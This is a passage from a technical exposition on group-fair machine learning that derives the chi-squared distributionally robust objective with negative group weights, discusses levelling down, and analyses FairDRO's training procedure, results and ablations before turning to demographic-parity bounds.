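5. One weighting reaches it. Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality when the changes are proportional to the deviations $R_g-\bar R$, with a positive factor. These changes add up to zero, as they must, and the adversary can scale them until they use up the whole radius.

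Writing $\sigma$ for the standard deviation $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$, the worst weights are

$$q_g^*=\frac1m\Bigl(1+\sqrt\rho\;\frac{R_g-\bar R}{\sigma}\Bigr)$$

A group's weight thus depends on how many standard deviations its risk is from the mean. If all the risks are equal, $\sigma$ is zero and every weighting gives the same value, so the worst-case formula still holds.

The fifth step relies on the set allowing negative weights. If the set excluded them, the formula would still be an upper bound, but the adversary might not reach it at a large radius.

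### When a weight turns negative

A weight falls below zero when its group's risk lies more than $1/\sqrt\rho$ standard deviations below the mean. There is a limit to how far below the mean a single group can lie. Suppose its distance is $d$. The other $m-1$ deviations must add up to $d$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which makes it $d^2/(m-1)$. Hence

$$m\sigma^2\ \ge\ d^2+\frac{d^2}{m-1}=\frac{m\,d^2}{m-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\le\sigma\sqrt{m-1}$$

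Every weight is therefore at least $\frac1m\bigl(1-\sqrt{\rho(m-1)}\bigr)$, so a weight can be negative only if $\rho>1/(m-1)$. This threshold is 1 for two groups, 1/2 for three and 1/7 for eight. Above it, a weight can be negative but need not be. For example, with risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, all three weights stay positive up to $\rho=2/3$.

In the 100-person example, the group error rates have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so the objective is $20\%+\sqrt\rho\times10\%$.

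| Radius $\rho$ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 40% |

At $\rho=1$ the ball contains exactly the mixtures of the two groups, so the worst case over the ball is the Group DRO objective. With $m\ge 3$ groups, no radius reproduces Group DRO, because a ball must have a radius of at least $m-1$ to include the weighting that puts everything on one group, and a ball that large also includes negative weights.

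Group A's weight is also the rate at which the objective changes with A's error. At $\rho=0.25$, an extra point of error in A raises the objective by a quarter of a point, while a point less in B lowers it by three quarters. Taking a point off B's error therefore improves the objective only if A's error rises by less than three points. Under Group DRO, it is an improvement however much A's error rises, as long as B is still worse off. A radius below 1 suits someone who thinks the minimax rule allows too much extra error in A. At $\rho=4$, A's weight is negative, and each extra point of error in A *lowers* the objective by half a point.

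At $\rho=4$, the original model from the first section scores 40%, and the model that shifts two errors from B to A scores 23.75%, the lowest and best of the four. Oddly, the levelled-down model scores 30% with 30 mistakes in 100, better than the 35% for the model that improves both groups and makes only 9 mistakes. The levelled-down model overtakes the model that improves both groups at $\rho=2.25$.

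### Why researchers wanted negative weights

Negative weights come from work on distribution shift. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, assume that differences between training domains indicate the direction of future shifts, which may be larger. A negative weight extends the line between two domains beyond its end. The 40% in the table comes from extending the first section's line for the average error, $10+20\pi$, to $\pi=1.5$, where $\pi$ is group B's share. No population can have that share, but it represents a shift 1.5 times as large as the one from A to B.

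Krueger and colleagues' first method sets a lower bound on each weight instead of restricting the weights to a ball. A bound of zero gives Group DRO, and as the bound falls towards minus infinity, the method comes to require exactly equal risks. Their second, simpler method penalises the variance of the risks. Xie and colleagues penalise the standard deviation instead, so the strength of their penalty is the square root of the ball's radius.

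Both groups of researchers tested their methods on coloured digits. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only a digit's shape errs 25% of the time. Colour matches the label in 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other. A model that uses only colour therefore has errors of 10% and 20%, and Group DRO selects it because its worst error, 20%, is below 25%. The chi-squared objective is $15\%+\sqrt\rho\times5\%$ for the colour model and 25% for the shape model, so it favours the shape model once $\rho$ exceeds 4. In a new domain where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, the colour model would err in 90% of cases and the shape model still in only 25%. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the methods with negative weights learned to use shape, while average-loss training and Group DRO did not.

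Raising the error in both training domains is sensible here because a large shift is coming. If the domains were groups of people and no such shift were expected, the same choice would raise one group's error from 10% to 25% and the other's from 20% to 25%, only to make them equal. Krueger and colleagues note that equal risk is the goal in fairness research but a means in their own work. They also warn that their method cannot distinguish a badly fitted group from one with inherently noisy outcomes, so it can make predictions equally bad for every group.

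Xie and colleagues showed that a network can have equal risks across domains without learning the right feature. They trained one on coloured digits to have the same preset risk in two domains, without rewarding low risk. Its best accuracy was almost the same as when the digits' shapes carried no information about the labels, so it had ignored shape and used colour. Models saved at two points in training had learned opposite rules about which colour went with which label.

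Their method for choosing the radius does not carry over easily to fairness either, because it treats the training domains as a random sample from a larger population of domains. They set $\sqrt\rho$ so that the objective exceeds the population's mean risk with a chosen probability. For three domains and a probability of 97.5%, $\sqrt\rho=1.96/\sqrt3\approx1.13$, or a radius of about 1.28. The sampling assumption may hold when the groups are hospitals, but it fails when they are men and women, who are not a sample from a larger population of groups.

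### From the variance to the largest gap

Fairness criteria such as the conditional accuracy gap use the largest difference between groups, not the variance. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest group risk. For two groups, each risk lies $\Delta/2$ from the mean, so the standard deviation is $\Delta/2$ and the penalty is exactly $\sqrt\rho\,\Delta/2$.

For more groups, the standard deviation also depends on the groups in between. It is smallest when one group is at each end and all the others are halfway, which gives a variance of $2(\Delta/2)^2/m=\Delta^2/(2m)$. It cannot exceed $\Delta/2$, because no risk lies further than that from the midpoint of the range, and the variance is never larger than the mean squared distance from any other point. So

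$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2m}}\ \le\ \sigma\ \le\ \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

The penalty is therefore $c\sqrt\rho\,\Delta$, where $c$ lies between $1/\sqrt{2m}$ and $1/2$. Jung and colleagues give a range of $\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2\,m$ for this coefficient, which appears to be inverted. In their own bounds, the gap is between $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2\,m$ times the standard deviation, so the coefficient should lie between $1/(\sqrt2\,m)$ and $1/\sqrt2$. The two-group value of $1/2$ falls within this range but not the printed one.

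More importantly, the coefficient also changes from model to model. With four groups, risks of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30% have a largest gap of 20 points and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Risks of 12%, 12%, 28% and 28% have a smaller gap, 16 points, but a larger standard deviation, 8 points. Both means are 20%, so the chi-squared objective ranks the first model as better at every radius above zero, although its largest gap is wider. A zero penalty always means a zero gap, but otherwise reducing the variance does not always reduce the gap.

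### The levelling-down objection

Jung and colleagues count it as an advantage that negative weights penalise the high-accuracy group "more aggressively" than positive ones can. The disadvantage appears in the case from the previous section, where no model can get group B's error below 24%. One model has errors of 16% in A and 24% in B, and another has 24% in both. At $\rho=0.25$ they score 22% and 24%, so training selects the first. At $\rho=4$ they score 28% and 24%, so training selects the second, which raises the error in A without lowering it in B.

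This is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues object to. In their example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can flag more of the Black patients whose predictions are uncertain. This catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, and at some point the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the only way left to close it is to miss more cancers among white patients.

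Parity methods tend to take that last step because parity fixes the difference between two rates, not their level. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the condition. Changing the least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to equalise the rates is to change such predictions in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other.

The levelling-down objection is older than machine learning. A strict egalitarian, who values equality in itself, would think that a city that abolished public housing had improved matters in one respect, since nobody would have more of it than anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues also argue that levelling down can do social harm beyond the direct loss. They cite *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools rather than desegregate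 them. The closure treated everyone alike but expressed contempt for Black residents.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In each, parity came from raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence of levelling down, because the worse-off group did gain and its gain might have required the other group's loss.

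Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. They trained classifiers on celebrity photographs with a range of existing fairness methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties on gaps, and averaged the results over 13 attributes. Gaps in true positive rates shrank, but every existing method lowered accuracy for both men and women compared with the same model trained without it.

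Their explanation also applies to the chi-squared ball. When a large network fits its training images, the variance of the group risks is close to zero, just as the largest group risk is in Group DRO. The gap on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group, and a penalty computed on the training data does not measure these. Random guessing satisfies equalised odds, so anything that makes a network worse on new images can appear to make it fairer.

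Zietlow and colleagues did better by generating extra training images for the group with the lowest accuracy. With 10,000 original images grouped by sex, the worse-off group's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, which would be a failure under a parity measure. With 160,000 images and four groups defined by sex and label, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, while average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. They recommend judging a model by its worst group's error rather than by the gap.

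A radius of at most $1/(m-1)$ removes the incentive to level down from the chi-squared objective, because every weight in the ball is then nonnegative and raising a group's risk can never lower the objective. Excluding negative weights at a larger radius has the same effect, but the variance formula is then no longer exact. Neither choice prevents the failure that Zietlow and colleagues describe, which comes from the difference between training data and new data.

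### When equality may be worth the loss

Defenders of parity can reply that a gap between groups is a sign of bias, whether or not equality is valuable in itself. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a class in which every student deserves a B, and a teacher who gives a C to everyone in one small group. The grades vary little overall, but comparing the group averages exposes the bias. On their account, any real system departs from a just distribution, and group fairness tests whether the departures fall on one group more than another. This is a good reason to measure gaps but a weaker reason to penalise them in training, since the teacher could also pass the test by giving everyone a C. Hertweck and colleagues accept that enforcing such a test risks levelling down.

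Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. It can remove an entrenched advantage that would be too expensive to extend to everyone, such as the lavish funding of men's college sports. It can also be a form of protest. During a lawsuit over same-sex marriage, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the law. A developer could similarly make a model worse for its best-served customers so that a company could not sell it until it worked for the rest. But someone has to justify levelling down in each particular case, and Mittelstadt and colleagues find that developers who enforce parity rarely do.

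A more general reply comes from *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), which studies decisions that hand out a fixed number of places, such as scholarships or hospital appointments. It proves that minimising the worst-off group's harm then equalises harm across groups, provided that a group's harm always falls when it gets more places. If another group had less harm, moving some of its places to the worst-off group would lower the highest harm.

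Suppose there are 30 scholarships for 40 qualified students in one group and 20 in another. If 24 go to the first group and 6 to the second, 40% of the qualified students in the first group and 70% in the second miss out. Moving four scholarships from the first group to the second brings both figures to 50%, and moving any more would make the first group the worst off. Levelling down would mean leaving scholarships unawarded to even out the figures, whereas here the second group gains every scholarship the first group loses.

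The proof applies to selection rates and to the share of qualified people a model finds. It does not cover ordinary error rates, because the supply of correct predictions is not fixed. A mistake about someone in group A does not free up a correct prediction for someone in group B. Scarcity is therefore a poor justification for giving a group's risk a negative weight in the chi-squared objective.

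The other solution is to limit harm instead of requiring equality. Training then minimises the overall loss while keeping each group's harm below a level $h$, or equivalently keeping a benefit such as recall above a minimum. Once a group is within the limit, making it worse off gains nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues tried this on census income data by raising the minimum rate of positive predictions for every group. The rate for women rose until it reached the rate for men, and then both rose together. This achieved parity without lowering the rate for men, but the models were typically less accurate than those from ordinary parity methods with the same gap. These results come from the training data. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, can set such limits, for example a minimum recall of 0.7 in every group for a model that classifies skin images. It can also combine demographic parity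 with a ban on levelling down.

Someone still has to choose the limit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests taking each group's outcome without any fairness requirement as a baseline, and requiring equality only where it does not level the better-off group down. For error rates, this baseline can be too strict. In the 100-person example, it would hold A's error at 10%, which rules out the levelled-down model but also the model that shifts two errors to A and lowers B's error from 30% to 20%. A 20% limit for both groups would allow that model and exclude the other three, but would leave a gap of 7.5 points.

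## FairDRO: applying the group ball class by class, and what it achieved

The conditional accuracy gap (DCA) compares groups within one class at a time, so a penalty meant to reduce it should do the same. Jung and colleagues therefore gave each class its own chi-squared ball over the group weights. They call the method FairDRO, for fairness-aware distributionally robust optimisation, and its training problem is

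$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_{y}W_y(\theta),\qquad W_y(\theta)=\max_{q^y\in\mathcal Q_\rho}\ \sum_{a} q^y_a\,R_{a,y}(\theta)$$

Here $W_y$ is the worst case within class $y$, and $R_{a,y}$ is the model's average loss on members of group $a$ whose true label is $y$. The weights add up to one within each class, so the adversary can move weight between groups but not between classes.

The variance formula from the previous section applies to each class separately. If the loss counts errors, a cell's risk is one minus its accuracy, so differences in risk are differences in accuracy. With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap, and the objective becomes

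$$\frac{1}{2|\mathcal Y|}\sum_{y,a}R_{a,y}(\theta)+\frac{\sqrt\rho}{2}\,\Delta_{\mathrm{DCA}}$$

With more groups, as before, the coefficient on the gap varies from model to model.

The X-ray model from the first section shows why the split by class matters. Its error rates for Black and white patients were 40% and 57% on enlarged hearts, and 11% and 6% on normal ones. The DCA is 11 points, so FairDRO's penalty is $\sqrt\rho$ times 5.5 points. Two simpler designs would miss most of this:

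- A ball over the groups' overall error rates would register a gap of only 4 points, because each group does better in one class and worse in the other.
- A single ball over all four cells would penalise a standard deviation of 21.0 points. Closing both gaps while keeping each class's average would lower this only to 20.0, because nearly all of the spread comes from enlarged hearts being harder to classify than normal ones.

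### Training with weights that can turn negative

The algorithm alternates between the model and the weights:

1. Give every group the same weight in every class.
2. Train the model for one pass through the data (an epoch), using batches with equally many examples from every cell. In each gradient step, multiply each cell's cross-entropy loss by its weight.
3. After the epoch, count the model's errors in every cell over the whole training set, and calculate the worst-case weights $q^{y*}$ from the formula in the previous section.
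4. Move the weights part of the way towards the worst case: $q^y\leftarrow(1-\eta_t)\,q^y+\eta_t\,q^{y*}$, where $\eta_t=1-t/T$, $T$ is the number of epochs and $t$ is the current one, counted from zero.

Over 70 epochs, the first update replaces the old weights with the new ones, an update halfway through moves them half the distance, and the last moves them one seventieth of the distance. The ball is convex, so the blended weights stay inside it.

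With balanced batches, every cell contributes to each gradient step, and the full count in step 3 keeps sampling noise out of the weights. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* describes an alternative that updates the weights after every batch. There, a group missing from a batch counts as having zero loss, so its weight shrinks regardless of the model's performance.

The exponentiated-gradient update that Sagawa and colleagues used for Group DRO does not work here. It multiplies each weight by an exponential, which is always positive, so a weight that starts above zero stays above zero. The update therefore cannot reach the negative weights that a large chi-squared ball contains.

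Jumping straight to the worst-case weights after each epoch, a procedure called iterated best response, is unstable. With two groups, each risk is one standard deviation from the mean, so the worst-case weights are $(1\pm\sqrt\rho)/2$ however small the gap between the risks. At $\rho=4$ the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and they swap as soon as the other group's risk becomes the higher one. Jung and colleagues observed such oscillations on criminal records, and the smoothing in step 4 damped them. On census data, the best model had a DCA of 5.76 points without smoothing and 1.99 with it. The difference was much smaller on the criminal records, where the DCA was 5.50 without smoothing and 5.20 with it.

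The two steps use different losses because error counts don't give a useful gradient. A small change in the parameters usually changes no predictions, so the slope is zero. Cross-entropy is a sensible substitute if all the weights are positive. In bits, it is at least one for a wrong answer and at least zero for a right one, so the weighted cross-entropy is an upper bound on the weighted error rate. Lowering this bound limits how large the true objective can be.

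This bound no longer holds when a weight is negative. In the 100-person example at $\rho=4$, the weights are −0.5 on group A and 1.5 on group B, and the objective is 0.40. Suppose the cross-entropy is 0.9 bits in group A, because the model's predictions are correct but have low confidence, and 0.5 bits in group B. The substitute is then 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.30, below the value it should bound. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so training could lower the substitute further by making the model extremely confident in a few mistakes about group A, while hardly changing A's error rate.

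Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the bound requires positive weights, but they still cite it as a reason to expect FairDRO to beat a rival method that puts cross-entropy directly into a constraint on the gap. The argument applies to FairDRO only at modest radii, where the weights stay positive. They searched radii from 0.01 to 100, and at 100 the weights for two groups are 5.5 and −4.5.

### Results on five datasets

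Jung and colleagues tested FairDRO on two tabular datasets, two image datasets and one text dataset. Adult has about 45,000 census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The groups are men and women. COMPAS has records of about 5,000 criminal defendants, grouped as white or non-white, and the model predicts reoffending. UTKFace has more than 20,000 photographs of faces from four ethnic groups, which the model sorts into three age bands. CelebA is the set of celebrity photographs from earlier sections, again with hair colour as the label and sex as the group. CivilComments has online comments, which the model classifies as toxic or not, grouped by which of five ethnic identities they mention. The models were logistic regression for the tables, a mid-sized image network for the photographs and the language model BERT for the comments.

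The comparison included nine existing methods. Three adjust the weights or sampling of groups, four penalise dependence on the group, and two treat fairness as a constraint. Jung and colleagues ran every method with four random seeds and tried a range of settings for each tunable method. For their results tables, they picked the setting with the smallest DCA among those that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of ordinary training. On Adult, this rule allowed accuracy to fall from 81.95% to about 77.9%.

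Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average over all the cells, with each cell counting equally whatever its size. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading on Adult, where a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right 75.2% of the time and has a DCA of zero, but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Jung and colleagues also trained every method, including the ordinary model, with a loss that gives every cell equal weight, so FairDRO had to improve on a model that already corrected for group size.

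| Dataset | Ordinary training: accuracy / DCA | FairDRO: accuracy / DCA | Smallest DCA among the nine rivals: accuracy / DCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.95 / 6.83 | 79.23 / 1.99 | PL: 79.49 / 2.55 |
| COMPAS | 63.29 / 14.51 | 61.97 / 5.20 | LBC: 62.04 / 6.03 |
| UTKFace | 78.83 / 19.42 | 79.48 / 14.25 | FairBatch: 78.04 / 15.92 |
| CelebA | 85.80 / 14.24 | 87.95 / 2.57 | PL: 83.23 / 1.46 |
| CivilComments | 78.12 / 12.24 | 77.65 / 7.07 | LBC: 75.85 / 7.04 |

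PL uses constrained optimisation to limit the gap. LBC adjusts the groups' weights during training, and FairBatch adjusts how many examples of each group go into a batch.

FairDRO reduced the gap on every dataset and also raised balanced accuracy on the two image datasets. It had the smallest gap on three datasets and the second smallest on the other two. The other methods were less consistent. PL, for example, did well on Adult and CelebA but had a DCA of 10.38 on CivilComments, while LBC had 4.92 on Adult and 6.67 on CelebA.

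FairDRO's leads over the best rival are less certain than its improvement over ordinary training. On COMPAS it led by 0.83 points, but both methods' results had a standard deviation of about one point across seeds. On UTKFace the lead was 1.67 points, with standard deviations of 1.26 and 2.47. On CivilComments the difference was close to zero and well within the noise, although FairDRO was 1.8 points more accurate. Jung and colleagues write that FairDRO outperformed the baselines in DCA on CelebA, but PL had the smaller gap in their own results.

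### Which groups gained and lost

For the three datasets with two groups, balanced accuracy and DCA together show which groups lost accuracy when the gap narrowed. Each class has a better-served and a worse-served group, and the accuracies of each kind can be averaged over the classes. Balanced accuracy is the midpoint of these two averages, and the DCA is the difference between them. The better-served average is therefore the balanced accuracy plus half the DCA, and the worse-served average is the balanced accuracy minus half the DCA.

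| Dataset and method | Better-served group | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary training | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| Adult, FairDRO | 80.2% | 78.2% |
| COMPAS, ordinary training | 70.5% | 56.0% |
| COMPAS, FairDRO | 64.6% | 59.4% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 92.9% | 78.7% |
| CelebA, FairDRO | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, PL | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| CelebA, MFD | 93.2% | 88.8% |

On Adult, nearly all of the reduction came from lower accuracy for the better-served group, while the worse-served group gained nothing. This is the levelling down discussed in the previous section. The better-served group may be women in one class and men in the other, so neither sex necessarily lost accuracy in both classes. None of the models that Jung and colleagues selected on Adult, by any method, exceeded 78.8% accuracy for the worse-served group. Logistic regression on these features probably could not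 have raised that group's accuracy much.

FairDRO did more for worse-served groups on the other two datasets. On COMPAS, the worse-served group gained 3.4 points while the better-served group lost 5.9. On CelebA, the worse-served group gained 8.0 points and the better-served group lost 3.7. PL had a smaller gap than FairDRO on CelebA, but it was less accurate for both groups. MFD, which trains a network to imitate another network's internal features while making them similar across groups, was more accurate than FairDRO for both. MFD would rank first by the accuracy each group received, but its DCA of 4.44 puts it third, behind PL and FairDRO.

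Simpler forms of reweighting can also reduce gaps at one group's expense. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tested one such method, which fixes the weights before training, with six types of classifier. Parity improved consistently, but outcomes worsened for the group in which the predicted event was more common. That group's false negative rate rose by 6.1 percentage points (82 more missed cases per 10,000 members) when it was a 20% minority, but by only 2.0 points when it was the majority.

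### Parity and the worst cell in the ablation

Jung and colleagues also trained models with six versions of the uncertainty set to find out which parts of FairDRO mattered. The table gives the DCA in points, followed by the worst cell's accuracy in per cent.

| Uncertainty set | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only (ordinary training) | 6.83 / 76.86 | 14.51 / 50.78 | 19.42 / 61.00 | 12.24 / 61.26 |
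| All mixtures of the cells (Group DRO) | 6.18 / 78.62 | 6.68 / 57.57 | 18.17 / 61.00 | 12.63 / 69.72 |
| One ball over all cells | 1.62 / 77.46 | 6.28 / 55.94 | 20.75 / 45.75 | 8.85 / 63.70 |
| All mixtures within each class | 5.89 / 77.67 | 6.41 / 53.59 | 14.50 / 63.75 | 9.16 / 71.52 |
| A ball for each class, no negative weights | 5.76 / 77.38 | 6.42 / 53.91 | 13.75 / 66.50 | 7.89 / 67.24 |
| A ball for each class, negative weights allowed (FairDRO) | 1.99 / 75.60 | 5.20 / 53.91 | 14.25 / 65.75 | 7.07 / 62.85 |

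Group DRO had a larger gap than FairDRO on all four datasets but a more accurate worst cell on three of them. On Adult, FairDRO's worst cell was 1.3 points less accurate than under ordinary training. On CivilComments, Group DRO raised the worst cell's accuracy by 8.5 points, but its gap was slightly larger than under ordinary training. Group DRO is therefore the better choice for minimax fairness on these datasets, while FairDRO is better for parity.

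The two methods differ because the worst cell often belongs to a class that is hard for every group. Group DRO puts weight on that cell even if the other groups do almost as badly in the same class. FairDRO responds only to differences between groups within a class.

UTKFace is the exception. Worst-cell accuracy was 61.00% with group DRO and 65.75% with FairDRO, which also had the smaller gap. One possible reason is that the borders between UTKFace's three age bands are blurred, so extra weight on one band can lead the model to assign it faces from neighbouring bands. FairDRO prevents weight from moving between classes. A single ball over all the cells allows it, and can even give an easy class a negative weight, which rewards mistakes on that class. With the single ball, worst-cell accuracy fell to 45.75% and the gap was wider than under ordinary training.

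Splitting the set by class accounts for much of FairDRO's effect when there are more than two groups. If the adversary can choose any mixture within each class, with no ball and no negative weights, the gap falls from 18.17 to 14.50 points on UTKFace and from 12.63 to 9.16 on CivilComments. The worst cell's accuracy also rises on both datasets. On Adult and COMPAS, the split alone hardly changes the gap.

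Negative weights made a large difference only on Adult, where they cut the gap from 5.76 to 1.99 points. On CivilComments they narrowed the gap by 0.8 points but lowered the worst cell's accuracy by 4.4 points. On UTKFace the version without them was slightly better on both measures. Anyone who cares about the worst cell as well as the gap might reasonably start without negative weights.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to Group DRO. Jung and colleagues chose every version's settings to give a small gap rather than high accuracy in the worst cell. They also trained Group DRO with their own smoothed updates instead of the exponentiated-gradient algorithm designed for it.

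### Why not penalise the gap directly?

If the worst case equals a mean plus a penalty, one could add the penalty directly to the loss. Jung and colleagues tried this, using cross-entropy in place of error counts, and it left a larger DCA than FairDRO on all four datasets. Penalising the largest gap within each class gave a DCA of 4.86 points on Adult, 8.55 on COMPAS, 17.58 on UTKFace and 9.79 on CivilComments.

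Penalising the spread of the groups' cross-entropy losses within each class left larger gaps than FairDRO on Adult (4.62) and COMPAS (9.74), and training failed on CivilComments because the gradients became too large. On UTKFace, the penalty gave a lower DCA than FairDRO (12.33 compared with 14.25), but its accuracy was 2.2 points lower.

For any one loss, the worst-case and penalised forms of the problem give the same gradient, because a group's worst-case weight is also the rate at which the penalised objective changes with that group's risk. FairDRO's advantage therefore cannot come from using the worst-case form. The practical differences are that FairDRO sets its weights from error counts on the whole training set, instead of cross-entropy on one batch, and changes the weights gradually. The smoothing experiment on Adult suggests that the gradual change matters a great deal.

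### Limits of the comparison and later work

FairDRO needs a group label for every training example, but not when the model is in use. Annotators had scored each CivilComments comment for several identities, so Jung and colleagues assigned each comment only to the identity with the highest score. Some cells were also small, including one with 336 photographs in UTKFace and one with 545 comments in CivilComments.

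Jung and colleagues implemented and tuned all the rival methods themselves. To save computation, they changed LBC, which normally retrains the model fully each time it updates its weights. Their rule for choosing settings also favours methods that give up accuracy for a smaller gap. On Adult, LBC kept 81.21% accuracy with a gap of 4.92 points, which some users would prefer to FairDRO's 79.23% accuracy and 1.99-point gap.

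The experiments also compare all methods mainly by DCA, which FairDRO was designed to reduce, although most of the other methods were designed for equalised odds. The two criteria are the same when there are two classes, but UTKFace has three, so equalised odds also depends on which wrong age band the model predicts. FairDRO's average equalised-odds gap there was 11.06 points and MFD's was 11.08, and MFD was 2.4 points more accurate. The experiments don't test demographic parity.

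An independent replication would settle some of these doubts, but none appears to have come out by late 2026. The journal version, *FairDRO* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025), is by the same four researchers. Three of them also worked on a later comparison on face images, *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which included LBC and MFD but not FairDRO. On CelebA, the largest gap between the sexes within a class was 47.1 points under ordinary training, 22.6 under LBC and 19.0 under MFD. A new method that also trained on photographs edited to change the person's apparent sex reduced it to 13.2. These figures are for the worst class, not an average over the classes, so they are not comparable with the DCAs above.

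Three other papers develop related ideas. *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare* deals with models that several institutions train together without pooling their data. It starts from a penalty on the variance of the group risks and replaces it with a ball over the group weights, because the variance is hard to compute when the data are spread across sites. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), which cites FairDRO, uses robust optimisation to even out accuracy across classes, rather than demographic groups, when someone deliberately alters the inputs to fool the model. *DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026), a method for medical images, puts a ball over the patients within each group instead of over the groups, so that badly served patients count for more in training.

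Recent benchmarks have tested Group DRO more often than FairDRO, with conflicting results even on CelebA. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025), Group DRO cut the accuracy gap between the sexes on a hair-classification task from 6.3 to 2.2 points. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points for the worse-served sex and fell by 3.4 points for the other. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), Group DRO narrowed the gap on CelebA only from 6.8 to 6.3 points and slightly lowered the worst group's accuracy. In the same benchmark, a direct penalty on the gap raised an equalised-odds score, where higher is fairer, from 81.9 to 93.9, but lowered the worst group's accuracy from 83.8% to 83.2%.

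## Combining an explicit parity penalty with a worst case: SA-DRO and ROAD

FairDRO's parity penalty comes from the uncertainty set and compares error rates. Demographic parity concerns decisions, so developers who want it usually add a separate penalty to the training loss, such as the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. This penalty needs no adversary, but it tends to move every group's rate towards the majority's. SA-DRO counters this by using an adversary that changes the group proportions. Equal overall rates can also hide gaps within age bands or occupations. To find these gaps, ROAD uses an adversary that chooses where in the data the penalty counts most.

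### Why parity settles at the majority's rate

Demographic parity requires a common rate of positive predictions but does not say what that rate should be. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, proved that under certain conditions the most accurate choice is the majority's rate. Suppose that one group, $a_{\max}$, makes up a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of the data, with $\delta>0$, and that training allows a parity violation of at most $\varepsilon$. The most accurate classifier then satisfies, for every group $a$,

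$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(P(\hat Y\mid A=a),\;P(Y\mid A=a_{\max})\bigr)\ \le\ \varepsilon\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{2\delta}\Bigr)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference between two positive rates. The violation $\varepsilon$ is the sum, over groups and labels, of how far each group's prediction rate is from the overall rate. With $\varepsilon=0$, predictions in every group have the same distribution as the majority's true labels. The bound is about $2.7\varepsilon$ if the majority has 80% of the data, but it rises to $51\varepsilon$ at 51%, which is too loose to be much use.

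The theorem assumes that the loss counts errors and that a person's features and group together determine the label. It also allows the classifier to be any rule, including a randomised one that depends on the group.

For example, take 100 loan applicants, 80 in group A and 20 in group B. In A, 24 people (30%) would repay, and in B only 2 (10%) would. The lender can tell exactly who they are, but must approve the same share $r$ of each group. The best it can do is approve good applicants first, which makes the error in each group equal to the distance between $r$ and that group's repayment rate. For $r$ between 10% and 30%, the average error is

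$$0.8\,(0.3-r)+0.2\,(r-0.1)=0.22-0.6\,r$$

This falls as $r$ rises, so the best common rate is 30%. At that rate the lender makes no mistakes in A, but it approves 6 people in B, 4 of whom will not repay. A common rate of 10% would avoid all mistakes in B but turn away 16 applicants in A who would repay.

The general proof uses the same arithmetic. If the common prediction distribution lies at a distance $d$ from the majority's labels, the majority's error is at least $d$. By the triangle inequality, the other groups' errors are at most $d$ lower than if the predictions copied the majority's labels. The majority has more than half the weight, so the average error rises by at least $2\delta d$. A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ can reduce the error by at most $\varepsilon$, so $d$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon/(2\delta)$, and each group's predictions may lie up to a further $\varepsilon$ away.

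With yes-or-no labels, the best common rate is the weighted median of the groups' label rates. This is always the label rate of a group with more than half the data, if there is one. Otherwise, it may not be the largest group's rate. For example, if three groups have shares of 40%, 35% and 25% and label rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, the best common rate is 20%, which is the second-largest group's rate.

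Lei and colleagues also prove weaker versions for three other measures of dependence between prediction and group, including mutual information. These versions bound the average distance over groups instead of the distance for each group.

### When the labels are uncertain

In real data, features rarely determine the label. Lei and colleagues extend the theorem to uncertain labels, provided that the features, excluding any that only encode the group, are independent of the group both overall and among people with the same label. This condition is extremely restrictive for a yes-or-no label. Each group's feature distribution is a mixture of the distributions for its positives and its negatives, and the condition requires the mixture and both components to be the same in every group. If the groups have different shares of positives, this is possible only when positives and negatives have the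 same feature distribution, so these features carry no information about the label.

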